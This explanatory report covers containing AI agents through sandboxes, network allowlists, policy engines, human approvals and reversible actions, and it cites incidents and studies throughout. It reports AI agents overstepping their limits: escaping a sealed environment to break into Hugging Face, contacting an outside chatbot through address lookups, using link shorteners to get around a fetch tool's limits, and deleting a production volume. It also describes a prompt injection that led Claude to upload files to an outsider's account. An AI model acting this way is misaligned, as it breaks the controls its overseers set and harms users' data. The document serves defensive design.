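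A request to the accounting service also goes through the proxy, which finds the name on the approved list, adds the credential if the operator has stored it in the proxy, records the request and forwards it. Claude Code's proxy also looks up the address for an approved name and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to the user's own machine or to certain internal addresses. Without this check, an approved name could be used to reach services the operator never meant to expose.

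The agent must not be able to change these controls. If it could edit the list, an instruction to "fix the connection problem" might be enough to open the network. Claude Code runs its proxy outside the sandbox and, by default, stops sandboxed commands from writing to its settings files. NVIDIA recommends enforcing the limits at every network boundary the agent touches, with controls the agent cannot access. In a cloud deployment, a firewall can block all traffic except the proxy's, so that a mistake in the sandbox settings alone doesn't open the network.

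When a command tries to connect to a server outside the list of allowed servers, Claude Code may ask the user for approval. In the mode that skips permission prompts, it allows the connection unless the operator has made the list binding. An operator who turns off the prompts because "the network is restricted" could therefore be removing that restriction.

Because most web traffic is encrypted, an ordinary proxy can read the name of the server but not the contents of the request. It also relies on the program to supply that name, so a program can give an approved name and reach a different destination. A proxy that decrypts, inspects and re-encrypts the traffic removes much of this weakness, but the operator has to install and manage extra certificates.

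A list of server names also can't distinguish between two sites that share a server name. If the practice and live versions of the US State Department's visa form had shared one, the list would have let Claude's applications through to the live version.

### Three designs at Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic compared the designs it uses for Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Claude.ai, a chat service that can also run code.

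| Design | What the agent's code can reach | What the user must judge | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai: temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files from the current session | Nothing about individual commands | Anthropic's own servers and other customers' sessions, if the container fails |
| Claude Code: process sandbox on the user's computer | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, approved servers | Whether a command or a new server is safe | The project folder and any readable secrets |
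| Claude Cowork: virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user has shared and approved servers | Which folders and connections to share | Those folders, and anything the connections permit |

The temporary container carries the least risk for the user but is also the least useful, because the agent has no lasting workspace and can't work on the user's own files. Claude Code needs those files. Anthropic considers it reasonable for Claude Code to ask users about commands because most are developers who can read them, though the sandbox also lets Claude Code ask less often. Office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands, so Cowork relies on a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's understanding.

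Neither local design fully protects the files the agent has to work on. If a Cowork user shares a folder of contracts and asks the agent to "clear out the old ones", the virtual machine protects the rest of the computer but not the contracts. The user can reduce this risk by sharing the folder as read-only or without permission to delete.

By default, Claude Code's sandbox also lets commands read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. With those defaults, the PocketOS agent could still have found the stray token. Its request to Railway would have needed approval, unless Jer Crane had already allowed that server for other work.

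A boundary also has to be in place before anything runs. Anthropic received three reports that Claude Code acted on material from a downloaded project before asking the user whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before acting on the material.

### Data that left through an approved domain

Cowork's list of allowed network destinations has to include Anthropic's API, because the product can't work without it. An outside party showed Anthropic how this could leak data. A file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to someone else's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

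Every part of the sandbox had worked as designed. Anthropic's mistake was to treat the allowlist as a set of safe destinations. When it approved the interface so that Claude could answer questions, it also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic now thinks of each entry as permission to use every function the agent can reach there.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy accepts only the session's own token, so an outsider's key no longer works. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because requests from Cowork look the same to the server as requests from any other customer.

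This was a prompt injection, but an honest mistake can expose data in the same way. Suppose the retailer approves GitHub so that its agent can download code, and an engineer tells the agent to save the customer list in "the shared project". If that project is public, the list of approved servers won't prevent the leak. Docker, which makes container software, warns in its documentation that approving a domain as broad as GitHub's allows access to everything on it, including other users' material.

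The repair worked because Anthropic could recognise its own session tokens. To do the same for another provider's service, an operator has to decrypt the traffic and find something in each request that identifies the account or project it concerns. It is often simpler to give the agent a narrower tool. The retailer could provide one that downloads code from three named projects and cannot upload, then remove GitHub from the sandbox's list of allowed sites.

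CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, also distinguishes between reaching a resource and having authority to act on it. It describes a gym's agent that had limits on which booking service it could call but not on whose reservation it could change. Anthropic's October report describes a related problem in which Claude used link shorteners to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool.

Anthropic also found that the hypervisor and standard isolation tools were dependable across its products, while the proxy it had written itself failed. Established tools have faced years of attacks, whereas a company's own proxy may have been tested only by the company. This is a reason to keep custom rules short and to test them more thoroughly than the rest of the system.

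### What enforced limits did to NVIDIA's testers

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, assessed several agents over six months. Where NVIDIA had enforced narrow limits on outbound traffic, the testers could not open their own connection to the agent's environment. They had to work through the agent by steering it, getting past filters on its output and restarting sessions after it began to refuse. This slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable.

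The limits did not stop secrets from leaking through the chat, because the chat also sends data out. A network rule can't block it without making the agent useless. NVIDIA gives no figures for the slowdown or for how many attacks failed, so its account is evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size.

The testers were trying to cause harm, so this was a harder test than most wrong instructions would be. But an agent that keeps working on a blocked goal can also try one path after another. Limits that force it to take more steps give a monitor or a person more time to notice.

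### Checking the seal before work begins

A short test from inside the environment could have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's hacking evaluations before the first run. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the network settings before every evaluation. The default sandbox has no internet access. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection are kept outside the sandbox.

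A sandbox test has to be run the same way the agent runs its commands. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, users should check the sandbox by asking Claude to run the test commands, because commands that users type themselves usually run outside it. An engineer who tests from an ordinary terminal may be testing a different environment.

The test should also cover more than web pages, because an environment may have separate paths for direct connections, software package downloads, internal services and website address lookups. Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that in September OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model after an agent used address lookups to contact an outside chatbot. For each path, the operator should try one connection that ought to fail and, if the path has an allowlist, one that ought to succeed.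 If every connection fails, the cause may be a broken test rather than a closed network.

A person can only check the paths they think of, so Anthropic also recommends having the model look for others. The model first studies the configuration, then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This should happen under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. In Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer similarly suggested that OpenAI could have asked its agent to examine the sandbox before putting the agent inside.

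A few failed attempts to escape are weak evidence that a sandbox is secure. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping on each independent attempt, it has about a 5 per cent chance of failing 300 times in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an evaluation of 1,000 runs would produce about ten escapes. Anthropic advises its partners to test sandboxes at length because evaluations can involve hundreds or thousands of runs. A model might also try less hard to escape in a supervised test than during a task it is strongly inclined to finish.

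Checks like these are better at finding mistakes than at finding unknown flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models got out of a sealed environment in July 2026 through previously unknown software flaws and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since built controls meant to prevent an agent from reaching the internet by breaking just one workload or supporting service.

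Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find that models had taken advantage of various configuration errors, though none led to harm outside the sandbox.

### Why an unsolvable task raises the risk

An agent usually stops when it finishes its task. If the task has no permitted solution, the agent can run out of intended approaches while it still has time, tools and a goal. Whatever it tries next is more likely to be something nobody planned for. Three of Anthropic's four intrusions began this way.

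OpenAI's published figures also suggest this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their unauthorized channel. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others ((93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47).

This comparison doesn't prove that the lack of a solution caused the behaviour. Some of the 198 tasks may have been solvable but very hard, and the agents involved also put unusually high effort into reasoning. Some agents continued after finding the right answer because they believed the grader required more. An agent therefore needs both a task it can finish and a clear stopping point.

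A sandbox can make a task impossible. If an engineer asks for a software update without realizing that the list of permitted servers omits the one that supplies it, the agent's connection will be blocked. The agent may report this, or it may look for the update somewhere else. Anthropic advises checking beforehand that a task can be solved, which a company can do by completing a sample task inside the sandbox, using only the permitted files, servers and credentials.

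Operators should decide in advance what happens when the sandbox blocks a command. By default, Claude Code may retry a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. The user often has to approve the retry, but it can run without a prompt if an existing rule allows the command. Operators can turn these retries off, so that the agent has to work within the sandbox or report that it can't.

### The costs of isolation

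McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, warns that strict network allowlists conflict directly with an agent's usefulness. An agent researching a subject can't name every website it will need in advance, and each new service requires another change to the list. Across many agents, this takes a lot of maintenance. Teams may be tempted to approve broad domains and leave them approved, which gradually widens the list.

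A sandbox can also fail to start. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model and the user out of the virtual machine, but still runs code inside it. Claude can now respond when the virtual machine crashes and help find the fault. Anthropic judges that the change weakened security only a little, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the code can access.

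Claude Code handles the same problem in a riskier way. If its sandbox can't start, perhaps because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without one, and the user may wrongly believe they are still sandboxed. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the program would stop instead, and operators can choose that setting. The sandbox is also off by default. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that most people who use coding agents run no sandbox, though it describes this evidence as anecdotal.

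Stronger isolation can slow an agent down. *Airlock* (2026), from Imperial College London, places the network and file rules in a second virtual machine, so they still apply even if the agent takes over the one it runs in. In the researchers' tests, file performance and the speed of short network messages worsened by less than 15 per cent, but network capacity fell by half or more. The researchers expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks. An agent that moves large backups would probably be slowed more.

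Isolation also hides the agent's activity from the security teams protecting its users. Companies often install endpoint security software, which monitors each computer for suspicious programs, and some customers asked Anthropic why theirs could not inspect activity inside Cowork. Claude runs there in a virtual machine, which the software detects only as a single program with hidden contents. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. McKerchar lists containers and short-lived virtual machines among the common blind spots of endpoint security software.

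Installing the security software inside the virtual machine would restore some visibility, but it would not reveal many mis-specified instructions. McKerchar notes that such software detects what a program does, not what anyone intended. If an agent deletes the wrong folder on its user's orders, the command looks like an ordinary deletion.

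## How do action allowlists and approvals stop a wrong action?

A network rule that lets the retailer's agent reach its payment service allows both correct and mistaken refunds, because both go to the same address. Telling them apart requires checking the request itself. A policy engine, a program that sits between the model and its tools, does this by checking each tool call against written rules before the call runs.

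The engine allows a tool call, refuses it or asks a person. It can base this decision on the tool's name, the arguments the model supplied and the current state of the system, such as which customer placed an order. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes such checks built as small programs that read the relevant database records without ever calling a model. When a check fails, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason so it can try something else.

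The engine also needs a source of facts that the agent can't influence. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes an engine that accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If the agent writes that the customer has confirmed a change, the engine ignores that claim. A real confirmation covers one attempt, so if the attempt fails, the agent has to ask again.

### A policy for refunds

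Suppose the retailer lets an agent issue refunds under this policy:

Each call to `issue_refund(order, customer, amount)` is checked before any money is sent. The call is refused if the database lists a different customer for the order, if total refunds on the order would exceed the price paid, or if the day's refunds would exceed $1,000. If the call passes these checks, a manager must approve any amount over $50, and smaller refunds are allowed automatically.

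Tools that only read orders and deliveries: allow.
Every other tool: refuse.
```

Last week 60 parcels arrived late, and an employee wants to refund those customers' $4 delivery charge. She types, "Refund $40 to everyone whose parcel was late." The agent finds the 60 orders and starts issuing refunds. Each refund names the right customer, so rule 1 blocks none of them. A few orders cost less than $40, and rule 2 blocks those refunds. The rest pass, and since $40 is below the $50 threshold, the engine doesn't send them to the manager for approval. After 25 refunds the day's total reaches $1,000, and rule 3 blocks all further refunds.

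The retailer has paid $1,000 instead of the $240 it intended. Without the policy, it could have paid $2,400. The policy limited the loss but did not detect the error, because each refund looked ordinary. A daily limit of $300 would have stopped the agent after seven refunds, but it would also have interrupted the correct instruction on any day with more than $60 of other refunds.

The engine has to keep the daily total itself and update it as it approves each refund. Otherwise, if the agent requests ten refunds at once, the engine could check all ten against the same outdated total. The retailer must also decide what happens when a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call through, which is more suitable for an experiment than for a payment system.

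### Allowlists and general tools

The last line of the refund policy makes it an allowlist. A blocklist instead lists the forbidden operations and permits the rest. If the retailer had blocked only refunds above the daily limit, an agent that reached the limit could have continued with store credit or discount codes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, asks what "deny" means when an agent can find another way.

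An allowlist that includes a general shell permits nearly anything a command can do on that machine. A blocklist of dangerous commands helps little, because a short script can delete files without using the usual delete command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a set-up script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

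A general browser similarly weakens the rules, since the engine may have only clicks to check. The refund agent is safer with a tool that issues refunds and no shell or browser. If the agent needs a shell, it should run in a sandbox without the payment credentials. Otherwise the agent could send a refund from the command line, with no call to `issue_refund` for the engine to check.

### Two policy systems under attack

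*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy engine in which each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. One rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. The engine applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

Nobody could write a policy by hand for every task, so a language model drafts one from the user's request. The model proposes changes as the agent learns more, for instance when an email shows that the task also needs the calendar. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. If it would, the change needs approval. In the tests, only 6 per cent of changes needed approval.

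The main test was AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data the agent reads. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, even though it automatically approved every expansion of its policy in the test. The initial policy alone cut the rate to 2.5 per cent. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent.

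Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe SEAgent in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy decides what each program may do. A language model labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads or writes, how sensitive its action is and how far its output can be trusted, and people correct the labels. The rules describe paths between labels. For example, one rule blocks a sensitive write if the agent has read unverified outside material earlier in the task. A handful of such rules can cover dozens of tools, but SEAgent allows any action that matches none of them.

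The table compares both systems with the engine Yu and colleagues built. They also reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using a smaller, open-weight model.

| Test | Successful attacks, before and after | Useful work, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, all of AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, banking tasks, rerun by Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
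| NOMOS, banking tasks | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| SEAgent, all of AgentDojo | 39.1% → 0% | See API-Bank |
| SEAgent, API-Bank, tasks with one tool | No attacks | 70.3% → 74.7% |
| SEAgent, API-Bank, tasks with two tools | No attacks | 79.3% → 71.3% |
| SEAgent, API-Bank, tasks with three or more tools | No attacks | 63.4% → 67.9% |

The rerun suggests that Progent can prevent more useful work than its developers found. But it covered only 16 tasks, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 31 percentage points, and the people who ran it were promoting a rival system. SEAgent's perfect record against attacks is hard to weigh against its useful work because the two results come from different benchmarks. On API-Bank, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled "unverified", before trying to record health data or book an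 appointment.

### Attacks and honest mistakes

Most tests of policy engines measure whether they stop attacks. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is benign, and Ji and colleagues assume that agents overstep only when an adversary prompts them. The $40 refund involves no adversary, and the instruction came from an employee. SEAgent's published rules check for a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool, so it would probably have allowed every refund unless the retailer had added its own rule about amounts.

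Better evidence on mistakes comes from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues found that 78 per cent of an agent's failures there produced no error message, so an operator would not have noticed them. Adding four checks raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, an old model, from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a larger repeat of the experiment found almost the same gain. The checks also raised GPT-5.2's rate from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but nobody repeated that test.

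In one airline task, the user gives false information to get a cancellation the rules forbid. The cancellation check read the booking itself. Agents with the checks handled the task correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 without them. The same kind of check should also catch a false claim made in good faith in an instruction, provided the database holds the true fact.

Yu and colleagues found that the engine cut the share of the agent's booking changes that broke the airline's policy from 66.3 per cent (234 of 353) to 2.6 per cent (3 of 116). The number of permitted changes fell only from 119 to 113, so the engine didn't achieve this by halting work. In the shop, the share fell from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent. Putting the rules in the prompt is less dependable. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had the policy in its prompt and still broke it in about 15 per cent of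 the episodes designed to provoke a violation.

In nearly all of these cases, the policy was sound and the agent broke it, so they don't show how often an engine would stop an agent that faithfully carries out a wrong instruction.

### When the policy is wrong

*ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that determinism does not guarantee correctness, and *PolicyBank* (2026) states that enforcement systems generally assume their rules are complete and correct.

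Errors in these rules can block legitimate work. One of Reddy and colleagues' checks looked for wrong baggage charges, and only 2 of the 42 calls it blocked were real violations. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn written company policies into rules. About 37 per cent of the rules it proposed for an airline and 13 per cent for a shop had to be repaired or rejected. The shop required staff to authenticate customers first, but the model's rule blocked every tool until authentication, including the tools that perform it. A telephone company's staff had to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model's rule banned requesting payment while a bill was overdue.

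Other errors permit too much, and people are slower to notice them. A policy derived from the user's request is especially prone to these errors because any mistake in the request can carry over into the policy. A model that reads "Refund $40 to everyone whose parcel was late" would sensibly write a rule that allows $40 refunds. The rerun of Progent shows a milder version of this problem. Of the 16 attacks that still succeeded, 12 involved two requests to pay a bill, neither of which named the recipient's account, so a policy based on those requests could not specify the right one.

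Progent's solver can't fix this, because it only compares each new policy with the previous one. If the first policy already allows $40, the solver won't flag that amount. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous requests and mistaken approvals can leave an agent with too much freedom.

A more promising remedy is to take some rules from a source other than the request. NOMOS derives its rules from the organisation's standing policy, so a typing error in today's request doesn't change them. Progent also supports fixed rules that override the generated ones. The retailer could use one to cap a single refund, but not to set a daily limit, because Progent's rules check one call at a time and keep no running total. Standing rules can also be wrong, but they would let the instruction's error through only if they were wrong in the same direction.

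Developers can also test rules before using them. NOMOS checks whether each rule fits the tools it governs, then replays records of earlier work to see which requests the rules would have blocked. The inverted telephone rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded. This replay exposes rules that are too strict, but it can't reveal a missing rule, because a missing rule blocks nothing. *ToolGuardian* recommends test scenarios written by independent authors, and mutation tests, in which developers deliberately damage a rule to see whether their tests detect the change.

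Human review of the generated policies brought successful attacks on Progent down to zero. However, Progent assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients, so a hurried employee might do worse.

Stricter rules can also stop an agent from completing most of its ordinary tasks. When NOMOS's compiler replaced one rule for AgentDojo's Slack tasks with a broader one, the number of attacks that got through fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent.

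### What an approval rate measures

Rules can't settle every case, so an engine sometimes has to ask a person. Claude Code could originally read files freely but needed permission to write a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 per cent of these prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated, a problem known as approval fatigue. Adding a sandbox cut prompts by 84 per cent, because most commands could then run inside it without approval. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a classifier now reviews actions in the user's place by default.

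The 93 per cent approval rate doesn't show that approvals fail, because it doesn't measure how many harmful requests users approve. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the user approves 930. The 70 refusals may include all ten harmful requests or none of them. When almost every request is harmless, even a careful user approves almost all of them. The 84 per cent measures only the drop in prompts, and Anthropic gives no figure for how well users judged those that remained.

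*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests. The researchers knew in advance that half of the requests were unsafe, so they could measure errors. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 73 per cent of all requests and 55 per cent of the unsafe ones.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* had one group approve or refuse every action in an assistant's simulated day. They too approved about 73 per cent overall, but only 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task. The two studies used different tasks and definitions of a bad action, so the gap between their results is weak evidence about the designs. It does show that the overall approval rate is a poor measure of errors.

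Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Nearly 90 per cent of that group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. But about a third let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to explain.

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Another group in the same study saw about 11 prompts each, compared with 18 for the group that judged every action. They first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, but the study can't show whether it did.

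Fatigue seems to matter outside the laboratory. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of file problems involving agents and linked 105 to user review. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. Some reports involved both.

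### Which actions deserve a gate

An approval gate works best for actions that are hard to undo or affect outsiders, and that are rare enough for somebody to examine each one properly. Fixed rules should handle any decision they can make. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends strict enforcement wherever a policy has a concrete definition. For example, the retailer can use its database to check whether a refund names the right customer, but it may need a manager to judge whether a furious customer should receive $200.

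The approval gate should also cover combinations of small actions. In the refund example, each payment was below the $50 threshold, so nobody had to review the $2,400 total. If any batch worth more than $200 had also required approval, the manager would have made one decision about the whole batch before the first refund went out.

Hossain and colleagues study a related problem, in which a harmless-looking step completes something the user forbade. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both acceptable, and the problem is visible only in the file's history. In tests that also used attacks, an engine that tracked where each file's contents came from cut harmful runs from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one small model, and from 58 to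 7 with another. With each model, the agent completed four fewer legitimate runs out of 120.

### What the approver needs to see

In the same study, better information helped people refuse unsafe requests. The conventional prompt gave only a short description of the action. Adding the exact arguments reduced approvals of unsafe requests from 55 to 43 per cent, and adding the user's original limits and a full log reduced them to 33 per cent. A fourth version organised the same facts around the combined effect of the action, with links to the evidence. It reduced these approvals to 24 per cent, though this last reduction could be due to chance. The typical decision took 33 seconds with the fourth version, compared with 16 with the conventional prompt, and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 92 to 86 per cent.

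The approver should see the exact action from the engine's record, because the agent's summary may repeat its misunderstanding. The engine should then run only the call that the approver saw, and request approval again if any argument changes. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the action can be undone.

Repeating the user's instruction helps when the agent has strayed from it. When the instruction itself is wrong, the comparison can mislead, because a request to refund $40 matches an instruction to refund $40. The approver also needs facts from somewhere else:

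> **Proposed action:** refund $40 to each of 60 customers, $2,400 in total
> **Instruction:** "Refund $40 to everyone whose parcel was late."
> **Delivery charge on these orders:** $4 each
> **Largest previous refund for a late parcel:** $6
> **Can this be undone?** Only if the customers agree to pay the money back

The two figures from the retailer's records give the manager a reason to question the request. The approver should be someone other than the employee who typed the instruction. The approval prompt might help her catch a typo, but it would help less if she were mistaken about the delivery charge.

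## What makes a wrong action reversible?

Suppose the manager misses the warning signs and approves the 60 refunds of $40. The retailer has overpaid each customer by $36. It can ask for the money back, but some customers won't reply. If the agent had deleted 60 order records instead, the retailer could have restored them exactly from a good backup. If the agent had emailed a list of home addresses to the wrong people, the retailer could not have undone the disclosure.

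### Undoing, compensating and neither

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever makes the repair must already have the authority to restore that state, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. An audit log can meet the first condition even when nobody has permission to restore the old values.

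An action is compensatable if a further action can lead to an acceptable result with known downsides. For example, a refund compensates for a wrong charge, although the customer goes without the money until it arrives. An irreversible action can be neither undone nor compensated for. Examples include sending a message, disclosing data, and destroying the only copy of something.

You often can't tell from a tool's name which kind of action it performs. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened closed browser tabs, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three. They also rated 536 tools that agents can call, judging that 333 change nothing and that 115 of the other 203 are irreversible. These are draft ratings made with AI help, and when Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI help, only about half of the ratings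 matched. Where they differed, Sufi's rating was usually more severe, so irreversible tools are probably not rare.

### Delays, copies and limits

Most safeguards of this kind work the same way whatever caused the error, but each protects against only some of the harm. The table shows how six of them apply to invented instructions for the retailer's agent.

| Safeguard | An error it helps with | An error it does not help with |
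|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | "Delete the old customer database," when the agent picks the current one | "Tidy the records, but do not delete any," when the agent overwrites them with blanks |
| Snapshots and saved versions | The same order to tidy, because an earlier version still holds the records | "Send the new price list to everyone," when the list contains private notes |
| Backups under a separate credential and in a separate place | "Keep storage costs down," when the agent deletes every backup it can reach | "Correct the stock figures," when nobody notices the mistake until the last good backup has expired |
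| Working on a copy | "This is the practice copy, so change whatever you like," if the harness always makes a copy first | "Find out why the supplier's invoices arrive late," when the agent changes the supplier's own server |
| Dry run, which lists a command's effects without carrying it out | "Delete the test accounts," when the search also matches 9,000 customers | "Wipe the disk on server 14," when the person reading the list also thinks 14 is right |
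| Limit on changes per minute | "Refund $40 to everyone whose parcel was late" | "Delete the customer database," which is a single change |

Delayed deletion hides data immediately but destroys it only after a waiting period. At the time of the PocketOS accident, Railway's 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made through its dashboard. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked Railway to recover a volume deleted on 13 April 2026, 11 days before PocketOS lost its own. An employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. So Railway's staff knew about the difference, and its documentation mentioned it, but the API still had weaker protection even though it was the faster way to delete data.

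On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that it had extended the delay to the API. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also delays the deletion of backups, and that it will revise the token settings to make each token's level of access clearer. He recommends making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast. Railway's own agent holds destructive operations until the user has reviewed them.

The delay covers the deletion of a volume but not the deletion of data inside it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had deleted tables with a database command and hoped to recover them as PocketOS had recovered its data. The customer was told that the two cases were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume through Railway's own interface. A 48-hour window can also close over a weekend. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive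 at 5 p.m. on Friday, the data is gone by 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

A snapshot records the state of a file, disk or database at one moment. Restoring it undoes an agent's later mistake but also removes whatever people did after the snapshot was taken. If an agent sets the wrong prices at 9 a.m. and the retailer restores a snapshot from just before then at noon, the retailer loses three hours of orders. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file erased a colleague's later edit every time. A merge that compared the file before the agent's edit, after it, and in its current state removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in separate paragraphs. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

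An error can go unnoticed until every clean backup has been deleted. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps scheduled daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If an agent corrupts a retailer's stock figures and nobody notices for ten days, every remaining daily backup contains the error. The retailer would need a weekly backup, which could be up to seven days older than the error.

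Backups also need protection from the request that deletes the original. ScyllaDB, a database provider, used to delete a cluster's nightly backups along with the cluster (a group of machines that run one database). It now keeps them for one day by default, or up to 60 days if the customer chooses. But the deletion request can set this period to zero, so an agent trying to save on storage could delete the backups along with the cluster. It could not do this to copies in a separate account for which it has no credential.

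Railway's staged changes are a form of working on a copy. A user or agent prepares changes, Railway shows how they differ from the current set-up, and nothing happens until someone deploys them. On single-server databases, this process also covers the archive for point-in-time recovery, which can return a database to a chosen moment. Turning off point-in-time recovery stages the archive's deletion, and the user can remove that step before deploying.

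A dry run is useful only if it changes nothing. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database query beginning with `SELECT`, the usual command for reading, can still change data by calling a function. The dry run should therefore use the tool's own preview feature or a copy of the data. Its results can also go out of date if the data changes before the real command runs.

### Twelve thousand records in two minutes

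If an agent deletes 100 customer records a second, and it takes two minutes for an alarm to get someone to stop it, the loss is 100 × 120 = 12,000 records. If the database accepts only 10 deletions a minute, the loss is 20 records, which an employee could re-enter by hand even if the backup failed. The same limit on emails would mean 20 wrong messages instead of 12,000, so it helps even with actions that nobody can undo.

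The limit has to count records rather than requests, because one database command can delete a whole table. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume with one request. The limit also has to cover all of the agent's sessions together, or ten parallel sessions could delete 100 records a minute.

A slow deletion may go unnoticed. If an agent deletes 10 customer records a minute, an alarm triggered by a sudden fall in the number of customers might never go off, and the agent could delete 4,800 records over an eight-hour night. A limit of, say, 200 deletions per task would stop the agent after 20 minutes and let a person decide whether it should continue.

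The limit also delays legitimate work. The engineer who wanted to clear 31,000 old rows from the staging database would have to wait more than two days. She could have a higher limit for staging than for production, or get approval for one large job after a dry run.

### Transactions for agents

Databases have long grouped several changes into a transaction, which takes effect either as a whole or not at all. Researchers have tried to give agents something similar. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) takes a snapshot before each tool call, so that a failed call can leave no partial changes behind. In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the transaction covers a whole task. The agent changes a copy of the files, while messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. At the end, the system checks everything together, then either applies the changes and sends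 the messages or discards them all.

Cordon can also refuse a task that would delete too many files. Because the deletions have happened only in the copy, no files are lost, whereas a rate limit would have let some deletions through. In 45 risky workflows, an agent without protection carried out the harmful action every time. Safeguards modelled on existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues built these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well it handles other kinds of error.

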